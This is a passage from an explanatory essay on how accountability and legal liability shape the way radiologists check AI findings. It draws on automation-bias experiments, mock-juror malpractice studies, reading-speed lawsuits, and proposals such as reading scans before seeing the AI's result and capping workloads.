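The earlier example of the unmarked X-ray shows how much this weakens the incentive. Ten more seconds of searching had a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a pneumothorax that the AI had missed. Suppose the radiologist cared only about blame, and one such miss in 30 came to light. Blame would have to be as bad for the radiologist as about 167 extra hours of work, or roughly a month, before the ten seconds were worth spending. With 30 studies waiting, it would have to be as bad as 500 hours. A lawsuit could easily be that bad, but having to correct a report would not be. Most radiologists also search for the patient's sake, and that motive doesn't depend on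 anyone finding out about a miss.

### When accountability improves judgment

Psychologists have studied accountability for decades, mostly by telling people that they will have to justify their decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this work and found that accountability leads to careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. The table compares the main conditions with the position of a radiologist who might face a lawsuit.

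| Accountability helps most when | A radiologist who might be sued |
|---|---|
| People know before they decide that they will have to answer | Knows this for every report |
| They don't know what the audience thinks | Can see the AI's answer, and a jury may see it too |
| The audience wants accuracy | Answers to a court for accuracy, but often to a manager for volume |
| The audience asks how they decided, not only how it turned out | Faces a lawsuit only after a bad outcome |
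| The audience is well informed | Would have to persuade jurors who have never read a scan |

In an interview with Beck (2017), Philip Tetlock put it more bluntly and said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows that the effect of having to justify a view depends on the audience. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, such as capital punishment, and told most of them that they would have to justify those views to another participant. People who knew that the other participant was liberal or conservative shifted their stated views in that direction. Those who knew nothing about the other participant thought about the issues in more complex ways, but only if they had not yet taken a position. People who had already taken one spent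 most of their effort defending it.

An AI result on the screen gives a worried radiologist a position that is easy to defend, much as an audience with known views does for someone giving a political opinion. Agreeing with the AI takes less effort than working out what a critic might say. The comparison is loose, because political opinions have no correct answer to check against.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

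Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report an event and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The researchers varied whether students expected to justify their performance afterward, and which part of it. Students who expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions, or their overall performance, made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who expected to justify their response speed did not make fewer errors.

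*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar result in an experiment where 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable.

The results were less encouraging for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors and double-checked the automation more often, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots, like radiologists, already answer for their mistakes, so a further reminder may add little.

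In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, an experiment on hiring software, reminding people that they were responsible for the decision also failed to make them check the software's output more thoroughly. Telling them that the software could be wrong did lead to more thorough checking. The paper suggests that people may feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, as they do when they share one with a colleague. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no benefit from accountability in moral judgments and cites two meta-analyses in which the effects of accountability on other tasks were also weak or variable.

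Most of these experiments were short, and in the ones on automation an experimenter with some authority was usually in the room. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview. Those who expected one played differently even with nobody watching, which is somewhat reassuring about radiologists who work alone. But Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A student who expects an interview in half an hour is in a very different position from a radiologist who has signed reports for 20 years.

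### Answering for both at once

Radiologists are usually accountable for both accuracy and volume. The students who were accountable for their overall performance were in the closest position to this, and they made fewer errors. However, they had no queue that grew when they slowed down to check.

In a busy department, a radiologist who falls behind hears about it the same day, but may learn of a missed finding months later or never. The pressure to keep up is therefore stronger than the pressure to be accurate, even if the radiologist considers accuracy far more important. Being answerable for the report also doesn't give the radiologist more time to read. A conscientious radiologist whose target is too high might stay late every evening or fall short of the target, but a department can't rely on either as a safeguard.

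The benefit of more effort is also limited. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss intelligence analysts, whose evidence is sometimes ambiguous. Pressure can't eliminate errors on such evidence, but it can change which errors analysts make. An analyst who fears blame for a missed threat will raise more false alarms without getting better at telling real threats from harmless activity. A radiologist who fears missing a cancer could do the same by recommending more follow-up scans.

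### What mock jurors punish

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects the blame radiologists receive for a miss. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), they gave more than 1,300 members of the public descriptions of malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. In the other, a missed abnormality in the chest had delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

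A second experiment used the same brain case with 282 new participants. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, and the radiologist had rejected the flag. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the counts.

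| The missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| AI found it, radiologist read once | 75% (106 of 142) |
| AI found it, radiologist read before and after seeing the AI's result | 53% (74 of 140) |

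Radiologists risk the most blame when they reject a correct AI flag. When the AI also misses the bleed, jurors judge the radiologist no more harshly than if there had been no AI, and more leniently if they know the AI's error rate. Liability is therefore weakest on scans where the AI has missed something, which is where substantive review matters most because only the radiologist can catch the miss.

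These participants read short written cases without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors, and most real claims settle before trial. The experiments are good evidence that AI can change how the public assigns blame, but they did not test whether radiologists read differently as a result.

### Agreeing to stay safe

A radiologist who fears this kind of blame can reduce the risk by accepting the AI's flag, without looking at the scan any longer. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, because a plaintiff can use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. The resulting caution causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests.

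Suppose a radiologist orders further tests whenever the chance of disease is at least 4%. The first experiment implies that a correct AI flag makes losing a lawsuit about a third more likely. If the radiologist weighs only that risk against the trouble of ordering a test, the threshold falls to about 3%. Roughly 28 in 29 of the additional patients tested would not have the disease.

Radiologists in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected far fewer of the AI's positive results in the second year than in the first, and defensive agreement could be one reason. But they were liable for their reports in both years, so liability alone can't explain the change. Radiologists who are answerable for their reports can still agree with the AI at very different rates.

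Some defensive agreement with the AI may help patients, since a radiologist who distrusts a good tool will sometimes be wrong to reject its flags. It doesn't help patients whose scans the tool leaves unflagged, where the defensive choice is to agree that nothing is wrong, which is also the fastest choice.

### Lawsuits over reading too fast

Lawyers have begun to use reading times as evidence. In a Florida case described in the American College of Radiology's magazine, the ACR Bulletin (2020), a man on blood thinners hit his head and later died of a brain haemorrhage that a radiologist had allegedly missed. The family's lawyer obtained a keystroke record showing that the radiologist spent 6 minutes 27 seconds on 691 CT images, or about half a second per image. The case settled for $2 million, so no court decided whether the reading was too fast.

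In 2025, a Georgia jury awarded $15.5 million to the family of a man who became paralysed after a fall. Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist's quick CT read convince jury* reports that a radiologist working at night from Thailand had called the man's spine scan normal. An audit showed that the radiologist had read two CT scans in about five minutes. The family's lawyer compared this with a New Zealand study in which the average radiologist needed more than 15 minutes for both. The jury also heard other evidence, so the verdict doesn't show how much the five-minute reading time mattered.

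Reading times can mislead a jury. A law firm's own account, Levin & Perconti's *$8.125 Million Verdict After Radiologist Spent 80 Seconds Reviewing X-Ray*, presents 80 seconds as too short for a chest X-ray that showed lung cancer. But Shin and colleagues timed radiologists who averaged about 15 seconds on a chest X-ray without AI results. The radiologist in the lawsuit may have been slow by that standard. The radiologist later named fatigue as the most likely reason for the miss.

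The ACR Bulletin says that no standard of care exists for how long a study should take, so radiologists have no minimum reading time to cite as a defence. It adds that time per image means little because radiologists scroll through CT images somewhat as if watching a film. AuntMinnie's *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly?* reports a stronger claim, that less than a second per image is the current standard of care. Part of the evidence is a calculation that an overnight shift leaves 0.86 seconds per image after phone calls, breaks and consultations. This is a good argument that one radiologist was no more careless than others, but it doesn't show that 0.86 seconds is enough, because it only measures the time available.

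The threat of such lawsuits gives radiologists a reason to spend longer on each study, but the Bulletin notes that a lawyer would probably not raise reading speed unless the radiologist had made an error. When the employer's targets leave too little time, suing the radiologist protects future patients only if it also makes the employer change those targets.

### Reading before seeing the AI's result

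If blame doesn't reliably protect attention, departments can try to protect it directly. The simplest measure is for radiologists to form an opinion before they open the AI's output. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* calls this the cheapest protection available. It also seems to lower the risk of blame, since support for the patient in the second experiment was 22 percentage points lower when the radiologist had read the scan first.

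The evidence that reading the images before seeing the AI's output improves accuracy is weaker. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues expect this order to reduce automation bias, but they present the idea as theory. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, members of the public judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI that was sometimes wrong. When its advice was wrong, they were less accurate if they saw it before making their own judgment. In Pesapane's own experiment on mammograms, radiologists followed altered advice about as often in either order.

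Recording the first opinion gives a radiologist something to show a jury, but it also commits the radiologist to that opinion, and the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that people defend views they have committed to. A radiologist who has written "no pneumothorax" might then reject a correct flag from the AI. This is less likely if the opinion is not recorded, but then nobody could check that the radiologist had formed one.

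Reading first adds a moderate amount of time. If it adds ten seconds to the 160 that an X-ray takes with a draft, a radiologist can report 148 X-rays in seven hours instead of 158, still 15 more than the 133 possible without drafts. On CT it could add much more time, because a full search takes minutes.

### Tests, marks and pay

Most errors never come to light, but a radiologist's errors on planted test cases would, because the person checking already knows the right answer. These cases are old studies shown with a wrong AI output. Radiologists would also know in advance that someone will check, so test cases come closer than lawsuits to the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review. One test X-ray a day would take each radiologist less than three minutes. At that rate, ten radiologists would together read the 96 planted errors needed for a rough catch rate in about two working weeks, but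 one radiologist would need almost five months.

The evidence for such tests is indirect. The students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy, and people checked more after learning that the hiring software could be wrong. Radiologists might concentrate on spotting the tests if managers used the results to punish them. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people can learn to improve their scores without improving their work, and that rules about procedure can turn into rituals.

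Pesapane suggests a less laborious record, with one line written each time the radiologist overrules the AI or the AI changes the radiologist's mind. Over a year, this would show where the two tend to disagree. It would not reveal findings that both had missed, and having to write a line for every rejected flag would give radiologists a small incentive to accept flags.

Showing fewer marks should save time, but a tool set to mark less will usually miss more, and the mammogram readers tested by Taib and colleagues did much worse on the cancers their AI missed. Fewer marks help most if the manufacturer removes false ones without losing true ones. If a department simply raises the threshold, its radiologists waste less time but have more need to search unmarked images.

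Paying radiologists a salary instead of a fee per study would remove one reason to hurry, though a high daily quota would undo most of the benefit. None of the experiments above tested pay, but the difference between students held accountable for accuracy and those held accountable for speed gives the change some support. The cost would depend on how much radiologists slowed down. If they reported 10% fewer studies, a department of ten would need about one more radiologist.

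### Caps and queues

Capping the number of studies per shift is the most direct way to protect reading time. Ivanovic and colleagues found more errors on the busiest shifts in the neuroradiology department they studied, but they did not test a cap. In *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology* (2022), Alexander, Waite and colleagues conclude that the evidence needed to set sensible limits is lacking, and that limits set without it can do more harm than having none. Muroff and Berlin, whose analysis Radiology Business describes, found no credible link between speed and accuracy in general. Such a cap would also count a wrist X-ray and a complicated CT scan as equal work.

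Managers object that caps lengthen queues, and they are right when demand exceeds the caps. Suppose ten radiologists without AI each have a cap of 133 X-rays a day, and demand rises by 5% to 1,400. About 70 X-rays then go unread every day. After 20 working days the backlog equals a full day's demand, and some patients will get worse while they wait. The backlog keeps growing until the department hires someone or sends the work elsewhere. In Britain the work might go to a teleradiology company, where some of the same radiologists would read it in the evening.

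Without the cap, the same radiologists would have 180 seconds per X-ray instead of 189. There is no good evidence that such a small cut leads them to miss more, so a strict cap could easily do more harm than good here. A cap is much easier to justify when the alternative is halving the time for a CT scan, as in the experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues.

A department that has just introduced a drafting tool has an easier choice, because it can set a cap before rising volumes use up the time saved. If each of the ten radiologists could report up to 148 X-rays a day and had to read each X-ray before opening its draft, together they could report 1,480 a day, 11% more than before the tool. At the 5.9% annual growth of imaging in England, demand would take almost two years to reach that level, though waits would start to lengthen sooner. The department could use that time to hire.
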